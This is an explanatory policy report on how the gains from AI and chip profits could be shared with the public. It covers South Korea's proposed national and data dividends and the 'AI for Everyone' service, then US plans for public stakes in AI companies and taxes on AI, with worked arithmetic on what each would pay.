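Part of each bonus also reaches the public through tax. An engineer with an income this high pays about 40 won of national income tax on an extra 100 won of bonus. The company can deduct the bonus from its taxable profit, which saves it about 25 won of corporate tax, so the state collects about 15 won more than if the company had kept the money. Bonuses and a national dividend compete less than they seem to, because large bonuses increase the tax revenue that would pay for the dividend.

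### What the July forum asked for

정 reports that other speakers at the 23 July forum, where Jeong Seung-il proposed suspending the chip makers' tax credits, wanted the gains to reach people outside the two companies.

Kim Seong-hyeok, who heads the research institute of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, asked for a system to share the gains across the industry, including with suppliers and workers on irregular contracts. Labour speakers argued that these groups had taken part in production, so the rewards should not go only to large companies and shareholders. Yoo Jeong-yeop of the country's other main union federation, the Federation of Korean Trade Unions, put more weight on fair pay and secure jobs.

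Lee Su-mi, head of the farmers' research institute Nyeoreum, worried that state support and economic gains were both concentrating in one industry and around the capital. She wanted the government to narrow the gaps between regions and industries while sharing the chip money. Her claim rests on need and on who gets public support, so it doesn't depend on farmers having helped make chips.

Lee Joo-ha of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy asked for a stronger safety net and better public services. Cho Yeon-sung, a trade professor at Duksung Women's University, wanted a long-term budget plan for research, training and suppliers. Only Oh Jun-ho, the basic income campaigner, proposed paying citizens directly, arguing that they had contributed and that the state had supported the industry.

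Suppliers have a better claim than most of the others, though it depends on the prices they were paid. If a supplier sold specialist parts at a competitive price, Samsung owes it nothing more, however much the finished chips earned. But Korean parts makers often sell to only one or two large customers, which can push prices below the competitive level. Breeze in Flow notes that employees can negotiate a formula with management because they work for the same company, while the rest of the supply chain has no similar arrangement. Since 2023 a Korean law has made buyers adjust contract prices when the cost of a supplier's main raw materials changes, but it doesn't give suppliers a share of the buyer's higher profits in a boom.

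South Korea's Yellow Envelope Law, which took effect in March 2026, may give subcontracted workers a way to bargain. Under the law, a company can count as their employer if it has real control over their working conditions. A subcontracted cleaner in a Samsung plant might then be able to negotiate with Samsung over the conditions it controls. The law doesn't guarantee a bonus, and bargaining would still favour workers who can stop production.

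South Korea made farmers a similar promise in 2017, when it set up a fund to raise 1 trillion won over ten years for farming and fishing communities, mainly from companies that gained from free trade agreements. Contributions were voluntary and fell far short of the target. Without a tax or a binding contract, an appeal to chip makers would probably fall short too.

### Lee's data dividend

A data dividend is a payment to people for the data they supply to AI systems. President Lee proposed a version of it at a cabinet meeting on 1 December, two weeks before the planned launch of AI for Everyone, the service this report earlier called AI for All. The fullest account is in 김 (2026), *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*.

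Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had told the meeting that the service's main attraction was free access to something close to a paid AI product. Lee disagreed because he thought Koreans used to foreign AI would need an extra reason to switch. The more people used a Korean service, the more data it would collect and the better it would become, so he wanted to reward the people who helped produce that data.

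Lee also argued that people place little value on free things. 최 (2026) reports in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* that he preferred users to pay something, even if they got the money back. The government could give citizens vouchers to spend on the AI service of their choice, so that a company's income would depend on attracting users. Lee thought that companies receiving a fixed subsidy for running costs have no reason to work hard. He suggested giving people who study with the service points that they could convert into local currency, a kind of voucher for shops in their own area.

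Bae's idea was to give people points, like airline miles, for sharing data from their activity on the service. He had suggested something similar in July. 박 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 “모두의 AI로 'AI 강국' 실현”…토큰·수익 환원 제안* that, under that proposal, people whose AI agents made a useful contribution could receive credits to spend on more AI. Local currency is more useful to most people because they can buy groceries with it.

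The government is still reviewing the vouchers and the data dividend, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). The idea shares a word with Kim's national dividend but differs from it in most other respects:

| | National dividend | Data dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state, from excess tax revenue | Not settled: the state, AI companies or both |
| Who qualifies | All citizens | People who use Korean AI services |
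| What it rewards | Belonging to the society that built the industry | Using the service and supplying data |
| Form | Left open | Points, local currency or AI credits |
| Link to chip profits | Direct, through tax | None |

Someone who never uses a chatbot would qualify for Kim's dividend but get nothing from Lee's. Lee's scheme, which rewards future use, would also pay a novelist nothing for books that helped to train a model.

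### What is one person's data worth?

If the government wants to pay people for data, it needs a price. Published estimates range from a fraction of a cent to thousands of dollars, largely because they measure different things.

| Evidence | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data brokers' prices, Financial Times, 2013 | $0.0005 per person | A person's age, sex and location |
| Google's reported payment to Reddit, 2024 | About $0.80 a year per daily user | Access to users' posts |
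| Facebook's revenue in the US and Canada, late 2023 | $68 per user in three months | Mostly advertising sales |
| Survey by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein, 2019 | $80 a month | What the median person would want for giving up personal data |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2025 | About $3,000 per book | Compensation for pirated books |

The Reddit figure comes from dividing a reported $60 million a year by about 73 million daily users. It is probably the closest to what Lee has in mind, since Google was buying ordinary people's writing for AI. Facebook's revenue overstates what users' data alone are worth, because it also depends on the company's software, sales staff and hold over users. The survey is hard to use because the same people would pay only $5 a month to keep their data private, one sixteenth of what they wanted for giving them up.

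Eric Posner and Glen Weyl were much more optimistic in *Radical Markets* (2018). They suggested that payments for data could one day add more than $20,000 a year to the income of a typical American family of four. They assumed that AI would take over a large part of the economy and that people who supply data would receive a share of income similar to the one workers receive now.

Economists would normally pay people for what they add. This works badly for data, because each person's contribution shrinks as more people join. Suppose a model's value is the square root of its number of users. With 10,000 users it is worth 100 units, and one more user adds about 0.005. If the company paid each of the 10,000 users 0.005, it would pay out 50 units, half the value their data created. The share would be even smaller if the benefit of extra data fell faster.

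The Shapley value, the method of dividing joint gains described earlier, avoids this problem. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied it to machine learning in *Data Shapley* (2019). Their method gives each piece of training data its average effect on the model's performance across all combinations of the other data. To calculate this exactly for 30 people, a developer would have to train more than a billion models, one for each combination. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by sampling, but even that would take an enormous amount of computing for a large language model. The values also depend on which tasks are used to test the model. A farmer's questions about rice disease may be valuable for a farming assistant but worthless for a coding tool.

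In the square-root example, the Shapley value gives 0.01 units to each of the 10,000 users if their data are equally useful. Similar users would therefore receive the same amount under a careful calculation of contribution, much as they would under an ordinary dividend, but the computing would be expensive.

A market in data would not solve the problem either. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in *Too Much Data* (2022) that one person's data can reveal a lot about other people. Once a company has conversations from thousands of Korean parents about school applications, the next parent's conversations tell it little more, and withholding them protects little privacy. The price of data therefore falls, and people sell theirs for too little. If people supplied their data through a union or a trust, they could bargain over the whole collection, much as Samsung's chip workers bargained over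 one pool.

### Paying for data or paying people to switch

Lee's scheme might reward people for what they contribute, or it might use public money to find customers for Korean AI companies. One way to tell is whether it pays heavy users who refuse to let the company train on their conversations. They would get nothing if the scheme pays for data, but as much as anyone else if it pays for use.

Bae's version is closer to a payment for data because it rewards people who share it. Lee's is harder to classify. He spoke of contribution, but at the same meeting he said Koreans would need substantial advantages to leave the AI they already use, and suggested benefits based on the amount of use, according to 문 (2026), in *李대통령, ‘모두의 AI’에 데이터 배당 제안…“세계 최고 AI 모델 같이 만들자*. Benefits based on use can reward customer loyalty, as airline miles do, without implying that customers helped to create the product.

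About 23 million Koreans use generative AI. If each received 10,000 won a month, the scheme would cost 2.76 trillion won a year, more than a quarter of the 9.4 trillion that the science ministry plans to spend on AI in 2027. At the Reddit price, their data would be worth only about 28 billion won a year. Conversations with an AI may be worth more than Reddit posts because developers can use them to see where the model fails, but they would have to be worth about a hundred times as much to justify paying 2.76 trillion won.

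Payment for use could also make the data worse. Someone who earns points for every question has a reason to ask useless ones, or to have a program ask them automatically. Companies would pay to process this material and then have to keep it out of their training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. Bonuses for corrections, or for conversations in subjects where the model is weak, would be more useful than points for volume but harder to administer.

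Privacy is another problem. The public services on the platform will include tax advice and personalised health management. If the scheme covered those conversations, people short of money would have the strongest reason to sell them.

A subsidy for Korean AI could still be sensible. A new service may need users in order to improve, but be unable to attract them until it does. *'모두의 AI'는 국민이 만든다* (정, 2026) argues that the project's success depends on how actively citizens use it and help improve it. The government may also want an AI industry that doesn't depend on American or Chinese companies. These are arguments for industrial policy, and they would justify a payment only as long as it brought in users who stayed. If the data are valuable to SK Telecom or Kakao, those companies could pay for the points themselves.

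### "AI for Everyone" as a benefit in kind

AI for Everyone is due to open on 15 December with a general chatbot and AI agents for public services. Government bodies plan 31 of these services this year and 15 more in 2027, when Bae expects the full version to be ready. The ministry also wants to give every citizen a personal AI agent from 2027.

Kim Yong-beom defended the project in July, when he was still policy chief. He called access to AI a basic right and said that a guaranteed minimum of computing was different from cash welfare. "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce," he wrote (quoted in Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). That is true for a shop owner who uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but less true for someone who needs help with the rent.

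The 512 Nvidia processors the state is providing for 2026 cost little compared with a national dividend. If each costs $40,000, the total is about $20 million, or roughly 600 won per resident. Servers, electricity and staff add to that, and the companies have to make matching investments. People who are happy with a free foreign chatbot would save nothing, but someone who now pays $20 a month for a foreign service would save about 360,000 won a year by switching. That is nearly ten times the yearly payment from investing all of the 2026 excess tax revenue.

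The number of people the service can handle depends on how they use it. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, calculates capacity from the speed of the processors. In simplified form:

daily users = (processors × tokens per second × 86,400) ÷ (6 × tokens per user per day)

A token is a fragment of text, 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, and 6 is the assumed ratio of peak demand to the daily average. Nam assumes that a processor produces 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model and that each user asks for four answers of 500 tokens a day. All 512 processors could then serve about 37 million daily users, more than enough for everyone in South Korea who now uses generative AI. If people asked for ten times as much text, as they easily could with agents that carry out long tasks, capacity would fall to 3.7 million daily users. A larger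 model would reduce it further, and SK Telecom's A.X K1 has about 500 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the model Nam used.

Running costs are a bigger worry than the hardware because they rise with every request. An official at an AI company told Nam that it was unclear who would cover them and how the service could support itself. The government has promised to help, but the companies must keep essential functions free even after the state-funded computing runs out. They are expected to earn money from premium features. Kim said the state should carry the early risk and leave once the market worked (최, 2026, *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*). If few people buy premium features, the companies will have to absorb the losses, reduce the quality of the free service or ask the government to stay.

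President Lee added another uncertainty on 1 December, two weeks before the launch, when he said the service should not be entirely free. The companies had joined a programme that promised free access. A fully refunded fee would leave most users no worse off, but people who have never used AI, who are among those the service is meant to help, would have to set up an account, make a payment and claim the refund.

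Quality will probably matter more than price. Bae said that the service had reached more than 90% of the performance of paid foreign products, but that figure means little unless we know the tasks. At least half of the service's AI models must be Korean, and the programme runs until 2030, according to *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026). Companies may use foreign models only where Korean ones can't do the job well enough. These rules help domestic developers, but they could leave users with a weaker product than they would choose. Vouchers that people could also spend on foreign services would show how many prefer the Korean ones, though much of the subsidy might then go abroad.

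## How could the companies that build AI models pay a dividend?

AI developers could fund a dividend by giving the public shares, paying taxes on the use of their models or on the capital behind them, or promising part of a future windfall. Sharing current profits would raise little, because OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet reliably profitable. Most of the American plans of 2026 would pay each person very little at today's valuations. The one that promises $1,000 a year would take a 50% stake in a large part of the technology industry. People in countries without AI developers would get almost nothing from any of these plans.

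### Little profit to share

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in November. SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion that quarter. A 2% share of operating profit would have raised about $1.3 billion from SK Hynix and nothing from Anthropic. Anthropic attributed its loss mainly to expensive contracts for computing power, and some of what AI developers spend on computing goes to memory makers such as SK Hynix.

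Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, so it may be close to steady profits. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had told investors it might break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. Even then, tax receipts could lag behind profits, because American companies can use past losses to offset up to 80% of a year's taxable income. A developer with enough past losses would pay the 21% federal tax on only $20 of every $100 of profit.

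Investors value these companies for their expected future profits. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation earlier in the year at close to $1 trillion. Shareholders can sell their shares for cash long before a company earns those profits, which is why most of the plans call for shares.

### What 2% of a trillion dollars would pay

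Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives 2% of its shares to a fund for the 340 million residents of the United States. The stake is worth $20 billion, or about $59 per person. If the fund pays out 3% of its value a year, each resident gets $1.76.

yearly payment = s × V × r ÷ N

Here s is the public's share of the company, V is the company's value, r is the fraction of the fund paid out each year and N is the number of people. For the fund to pay everyone $1,000 a year with the same 2% stake and 3% payout, the company would have to be worth about $567 trillion, more than four times what the world produces in a year.

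The Economist did a similar calculation in *How to share AI riches* (11 June 2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave 3% of their shares and the fund grew for a decade before paying out 4% a year, Americans would get about $20 each. If the companies became ten or twenty times as valuable, the payment would still be only a few hundred dollars.

The fund also needs cash to make these payments, and young AI companies generally pay no dividends to shareholders, so it would have to sell shares. A fund that sold 3% of its holding every year would have 74% of its shares left after ten years. Selling does no harm if the fund only wants income and the share price rises fast enough, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the public to keep its shareholder votes.

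### Shares as a gift

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, in a 13-page paper of policy ideas. On its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory". In the passage Futurism quotes, OpenAI suggests that policymakers and AI companies work out together how to provide the fund's first money. The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. The passage doesn't specify a percentage or where the money would come from.

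*Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately suggesting government ownership to American officials since early 2025. On 5 June President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". Industry sources told Fortune to expect donations of 1% to 5% of each company. Taxpayers would pay nothing for the shares, but the administration would probably have to get authority from Congress to hold them or use a government-linked body. *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash. The term usually means giving people assets or opportunities at the start, so that there is less inequality to correct later.

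The Financial Times reported on 2 July that Altman wanted each leading AI company to contribute 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). It was unclear whether the others would agree, according to *OpenAI will US-Regierung Anteile übertragen* (trend.at, 2026). A person close to Anthropic said the company was not discussing a stake with the administration in June. By October none of the public funds existed, although some state pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic shares they already held, according to *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* (Hornstein).

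When a company donates new shares, its existing shareholders bear the cost because each owns a smaller part of the company. To give away a fraction s, a company with 100 shares has to issue 100 × s ÷ (1 − s) new ones, or about 5.3 for a 5% stake and 100 for a 50% stake. The Economist points out that Altman has no shares in OpenAI, so the cost would fall on Microsoft, other investors and, once the company lists its shares, pension funds and small savers.

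Anthropic set up a fund of its own in October. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations". Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (2026) puts the value of the shares at $48 billion. That would be about $141 per US resident, but the company has not promised to pay every resident.

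Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares Anthropic's announcement with the document it filed eight days later for its planned share listing. According to the filing, Anthropic has contributed the shares to a subsidiary it wholly owns. Its board decides where the money goes until it approves a governance structure. The board may also add up to 2% each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the listing price. If the price more than tripled and the board chose to add shares each time, the total could reach about 11%.

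Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Most of that comes from earlier pledges by its founders and from a programme that matches employees' donations. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the new fund but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that it was hard to discuss something so abstract.

### Shares as a tax

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June, would take far more from large AI companies by imposing a one-time 50% tax on their stock, payable in shares. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI-related work, including data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services, according to the accountants' society NYSSCPA.

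In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the estimate is that a fund of that size could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, and it shows how much has to change to get there from the $1.76 in the earlier example:

| Assumption, each added to the one above | Yearly payment per resident |
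|---|---|
| 2% of a company worth $1 trillion, with 3% paid out | $1.76 |
| Take 50% of the company | $44 |
| Take 50% of companies worth $14 trillion | $618 |
| Pay out 5% a year | $1,029 |

Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at less than $2 trillion combined in June. Most of the $14 trillion must therefore come from bigger companies that do many other things, which is presumably why the bill would make them split off their AI businesses. To split Google, for example, someone would have to decide how much of its search engine counts as AI.

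Sanders also wants the fund to have control over the companies. A commission of seven, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. This conflicts with the cash payments, because selling shares to fund them would reduce the fund's votes. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years.

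His office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if they lose value. The state would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund and its payments would shrink along with the share price. LPE Project defends the tax because its cost would fall mainly on shareholders, whereas the Trump administration has spent public money on stakes in more than 20 companies. The Economist thinks that compulsory transfers on this scale would be hard to distinguish from expropriation and would deter investment. As with a surprise windfall tax, the effect on investment would depend largely on whether investors believe the state will do it only once.

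Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. But Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon unexpectedly agrees with Sanders that the government should take half of the companies' shares.

### Taxing use and capital

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would start only if AI seriously damaged employment. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he compares it to fire insurance. Payments would begin after a sustained fall in the share of people in the labour force, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. The money would fund direct payments, training and education, and public bodies that oversee AI safety.

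Part of the dividend would come from a tax on tokens, the units AI companies use to measure how much customers consume. Such a tax raises money even from a company that makes a loss. For example, a 2% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $340 million, about $1 per US resident. If Anthropic had paid the tax without raising prices, its operating loss would have grown to $907 million. But customers, including hospitals and small businesses that are not replacing workers, would probably pay some of it through higher prices.

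A tax on each token is harder to design than a tax on sales. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens adds 5% to a price of $2, but 50% if competition cuts the price to 20 cents. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and a business that runs a free model on its own computers has no AI supplier to collect the tax.

Bores would also give the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose the state holds warrants for 2% of a company at a price that values it at $3 trillion. If the company is worth $2 trillion, the warrants pay nothing. If it reaches $5 trillion, the state gains 2% of the extra $2 trillion, which is $40 billion, or about $118 per resident, ignoring the effect of issuing new shares. Warrants suit an insurance policy because they cost the company little unless its value rises far above the fixed price, but that value may not closely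 track job losses. A developer might become very valuable by making workers more productive, or it might destroy many jobs while competition keeps its own profits low.

The triggers for payments also need work. A trigger based on labour force participation could be set off by an ageing population, even if AI had taken no jobs. Bores wants payments to depend on conditions rather than political discretion, but legislators would have to choose the thresholds, and they could later ignore them, as Alaska's legislators did with the state's dividend formula once it became expensive.

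His remaining idea is to reduce the tax deductions for AI equipment where AI leads to less work for people, since companies can deduct the cost of that equipment but pay extra taxes when they hire. The tax authority would have to decide why a company employs fewer people than it might have.

Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax the capital more directly. In a 27 May notice for her article *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Warren (2026) says it is time to "tax AI and invest in people". The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, summarises the plan as a tax on data centres' electricity and a wealth tax on AI billionaires, with the proceeds going to displaced workers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023. A hypothetical tax of one cent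 per kilowatt-hour would have raised $1.76 billion, or about $5 per resident. Meters would make the tax easy to collect, and it would encourage companies to save power. But it would tax a video archive as heavily as a model that replaces lawyers if both used the same amount of electricity.

The Economist considers a broader version, a yearly levy of 0.2% on the market value of AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies. It would raise about $40 billion a year, or $118 per resident. With a levy this broad, nobody has to guess which part of the industry will end up with the profits. As the article notes, electricity transformed the economy, but a fund that held only power companies would have done badly.

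In a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would collect 2.5% of the value of every large company each year, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, in cash. Every adult would receive a share. He estimated that payments could reach $13,500 a year within a decade if both companies and land doubled in value. The plan differs from the 5% offer of 2026 mostly in scale. Ten years of a 2.5% levy would transfer more than a fifth of each company, and the levy would cover all large companies instead of a few AI developers. No government adopted it. By May 2026, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), Altman preferred "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment.

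### Promising a windfall before it arrives

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The idea was that companies may find it easier to make this promise before they have earned such profits.

Under the report's illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profit below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company would start paying once its yearly profit passed $120 billion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or $21 for each person in the world.

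OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing today. Samsung, which does not lead the world in building AI models, would owe $0.7 billion if it had signed. Its operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 was about $190 billion, and it would owe 1% of the $70 billion above the threshold. The clause was meant for whoever built transformative AI, and when it was written, no one could have known that a memory maker would reach the threshold before most AI developers.

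A company that signs the clause pays nothing if the windfall never comes, so one that thinks a windfall unlikely may accept terms that it would later reject. But the clause has to remain binding when the money arrives, and OpenAI's history gives reason to doubt that it would. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the limit with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. That stake is very valuable and may prove worth more than the old promise, but the people who would have benefited from the excess had no vote on the change.

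### Do these people agree?

Trump, Sanders, Altman and Bannon all want the public to own part of the AI companies. Saunders argues that this agreement hides a fight over who would control the money and what it would be for. The details of the current plans support him:

| Plan | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who controls the money | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Citizens | Discussion paper |
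| Trump's and Altman's donated shares | Shareholders of companies that volunteer | A company's decision to give | The federal government or a linked body | The American public, by a route not yet chosen | Talks; no fund by October |
| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of large AI companies | Passage of the law | A commission of seven | Everyone in America, plus public services | Introduced, unlikely to pass |
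| Warren's taxes | Data centres and AI billionaires | Electricity use and wealth | The federal government | Displaced workers | Proposal |
| Bores's AI Dividend | AI users, shareholders and companies that automate | Damage to jobs or wages, or growth without jobs | The federal government | Americans, training and AI oversight | Campaign proposal |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders | A board decision | Anthropic's board | Nonprofits or chosen groups | Holds shares; rules to follow |

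Saunders expects the left to want a public fund that pays for health care, housing and childcare, and the right to want one that sends everybody a cheque instead of funding government programmes. He says these visions "do not meet in the middle". This goes a little too far, because Alaska uses one fund for both public services and a dividend, though Alaskans argue every year about how to split the money.

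Others reject both versions. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, the investor Scott Stanford complains that every proposal leaves the shares with the government. Saunders writes that many voters would rather have a job than any payment. He favours the approach of policy writers Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, who oppose both public stakes and a universal basic income. They would raise the general tax on corporate profits and pay companies to keep hiring and training young people.

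People can easily agree on a phrase like "national dividend" without agreeing on a policy. Saunders's essay, for example, says South Korea is already considering a tax on chip makers' excess profits under that name, but Kim had proposed spending tax that the companies already owed.

### Would a government that owns shares regulate less?

A government with shares in an AI company loses money when a safety rule lowers the company's value. If the rule cuts the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, a 5% stake loses $5 billion and a 50% stake loses $50 billion. The Economist warns that politicians might avoid strict safety rules and competition cases, or rescue failing companies.

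But the government already has a similar interest through tax. At a rate of 21%, it gets $21 of every $100 of taxable profit. A 5% stake in the remaining $79 adds about $4, which raises the government's interest by less than a fifth, while a 50% stake adds almost $40 and nearly triples it. It is therefore easy to exaggerate the danger from a small donation, at least in money terms.

A more important difference between shares and tax is that owning shares can give the state a reason to protect a company from competition. If the state owns part of OpenAI and none of a competitor, its stake can lose value when customers switch to the competitor. With corporate tax, the state loses little from the switch, because every profitable company pays. The Economist recommends holding a broad fund of shares across the economy, which would remove most of this bias. But the state would then give up the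 votes that Sanders wants to use as a form of regulation.

Saunders adds that the government is also a customer. In the same week that Trump spoke about shares, he brought the leading developers into a voluntary security review of new models and told the military to adopt their products. The United States has both regulated defence contractors and bought from them for decades, and Saunders thinks it has managed the resulting conflicts badly. It has less experience of also owning part of the companies it regulates and buys from.

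### What a gift can buy

Companies may offer shares partly to win goodwill and avoid regulation. Nolan reports that Altman raised the idea again in June during wider talks about AI regulation. A donation before a share listing is a cheap way to win political goodwill. Rao (2026) notes in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that Anthropic made its pledge before its listing, as public hostility to AI grew. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet and public life, suggests in Prospect that companies may be trying to protect themselves against regulation.

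Donating shares could be very good insurance against costly laws. For a company worth $850 billion, a 5% donation costs shareholders $42.5 billion. If it prevented a law that would have cut the company's value by 10%, it would save them twice as much. This doesn't show that Altman or Anthropic's founders are insincere, and the money would be just as useful to the people who received it. But because of this incentive, legislators should decide on safety rules separately and promise nothing in return for shares.

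Leicht made a related complaint about OpenAI's April paper, whose ideas he thought could give the company cover for avoiding regulation (Goldman, 2026). Futurism objected that OpenAI would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts when it could have called for better unemployment insurance. OpenAI's paper also proposed a four-day week and taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour. But companies can accept a fund more easily than a tax, and politicians could announce a fund and postpone the other measures. At $1.76 a year, or even $20, the payment would barely help someone who had lost a salary. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the offer is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage.

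Saunders thinks that people trust a concession they have won more than a gift, because the giver can take a gift back. He also offers the best counterexample, the social insurance that Otto von Bismarck introduced in Germany in the 1880s. Bismarck wanted to weaken the socialists and did not wait for them to force him, and the insurance lasted. But he could bind employers by law, whereas Anthropic's board can change its mind about future contributions, and nobody outside the company can yet force it to contribute.

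### Countries without AI developers

Sanders says that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but his bill would pay only people in America. Trump's, Warren's and Bores's plans have the same limit, as national politicians' plans usually do. A novelist in Nairobi whose books helped train an American model would receive nothing under any of these plans. South Korea can at least tax its chip makers, but most countries have neither a leading AI developer nor a company that earns much by supplying one.

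Such a country could buy shares. Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds already own part of Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the Korean company SK Telecom invested $100 million in it in 2023. Shares could protect a country if AI companies grow rich by taking over its workers' jobs. But a government that buys them today pays a market price that already reflects the profits investors expect, and it receives no compensation for what its people contributed. Missing the boom would also hurt the poorest countries most, and their governments have the least money to invest.

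A country could tax the use of AI services without owning shares in the companies or getting help from Washington. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $1 billion a year on foreign AI services. A 10% tax would raise up to $100 million, or $2 per person. If the foreign companies raise their prices by the full amount of the tax, the country's own users pay it, and the tax only moves money among residents. The country gains money from abroad only to the extent that the companies accept lower prices before tax. The United States may also retaliate. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

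Private donations might reach poorer countries sooner than any tax. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and often supports global health, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Money spent on malaria nets in Malawi would help people more than the same amount split equally among everyone in the world. Split that way, Anthropic's $48 billion fund would give each person about $6, once. But the donors would choose the countries and causes, and people in those countries would have no right to the money and no say in how much came the following year.

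## Who supports and opposes a dividend in South Korea?

The leader of the ruling Democratic Party wants South Korea to consider a dividend from excess tax revenue, and the main opposition People Power Party opposes it. The government has not proposed a dividend and has chosen the Future Response Fund instead. Public opinion is unclear because no published poll appears to have covered the idea.

### Lee Jae-myung's earlier payments

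President Lee started a "youth dividend" in 2016, ten years before Kim Yong-beom wrote his essay, when he was mayor of Seongnam, a city just south of Seoul. It was for 24-year-olds who had lived in the city for at least three years. Lee planned to give each of them 1 million won a year in vouchers for local shops, but the conservative national government objected and the city paid only half at first. In 2019, as governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, he introduced a similar payment called a "youth basic income".

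When Lee Jae-myung was running for president in 2021, he promised everyone 1 million won a year by the end of his term, and twice as much for people aged 19 to 29. Late in the campaign he said he would not push this through if voters remained opposed. He narrowly lost. In his winning 2025 campaign he talked much more about economic growth, but that summer his government still gave everyone at least 150,000 won in spending vouchers. It has since begun a trial that pays residents of selected rural counties 150,000 won a month. Kim's essay listed a basic income for farming and fishing communities as a possible use of the dividend, so Kim was partly suggesting more money for something the government was already testing.

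None of these payments depended on AI profits. Lee made that connection in March 2025, three months before he became president, when he imagined a Korean company as successful as Nvidia with 30% of it belonging to the public. He said people might then need to rely less on taxes. Public ownership of a company goes much further than Kim's plan, which would use tax that companies already owe.

As president, Lee has promoted an "AI basic society". He uses "basic society" to mean a country that guarantees everyone some income and essentials such as housing, health care and education. According to Asia Business Daily, Lee has repeatedly argued that AI could raise productivity and company profits while making jobs and incomes more unequal, so the country needs institutions to share the gains.

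On 9 June 2026 about 40 officials and members of two government committees met to discuss the programme, ZDNet Korea reports, and the science ministry promised to consult the public and industry and produce a plan by the end of the year. The meeting mainly covered public services, the social safety net and democratic governance. Geum Min, a long-standing basic income campaigner who chairs a panel on one of the committees, said that an AI basic society should be based on safe AI, access for everyone and profit sharing. Of these three, the government has done the most on access, through AI for Everyone. Geum's remark shows that profit sharing has support inside the programme, but it doesn't commit the government to a dividend.

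### How the parties answered in May

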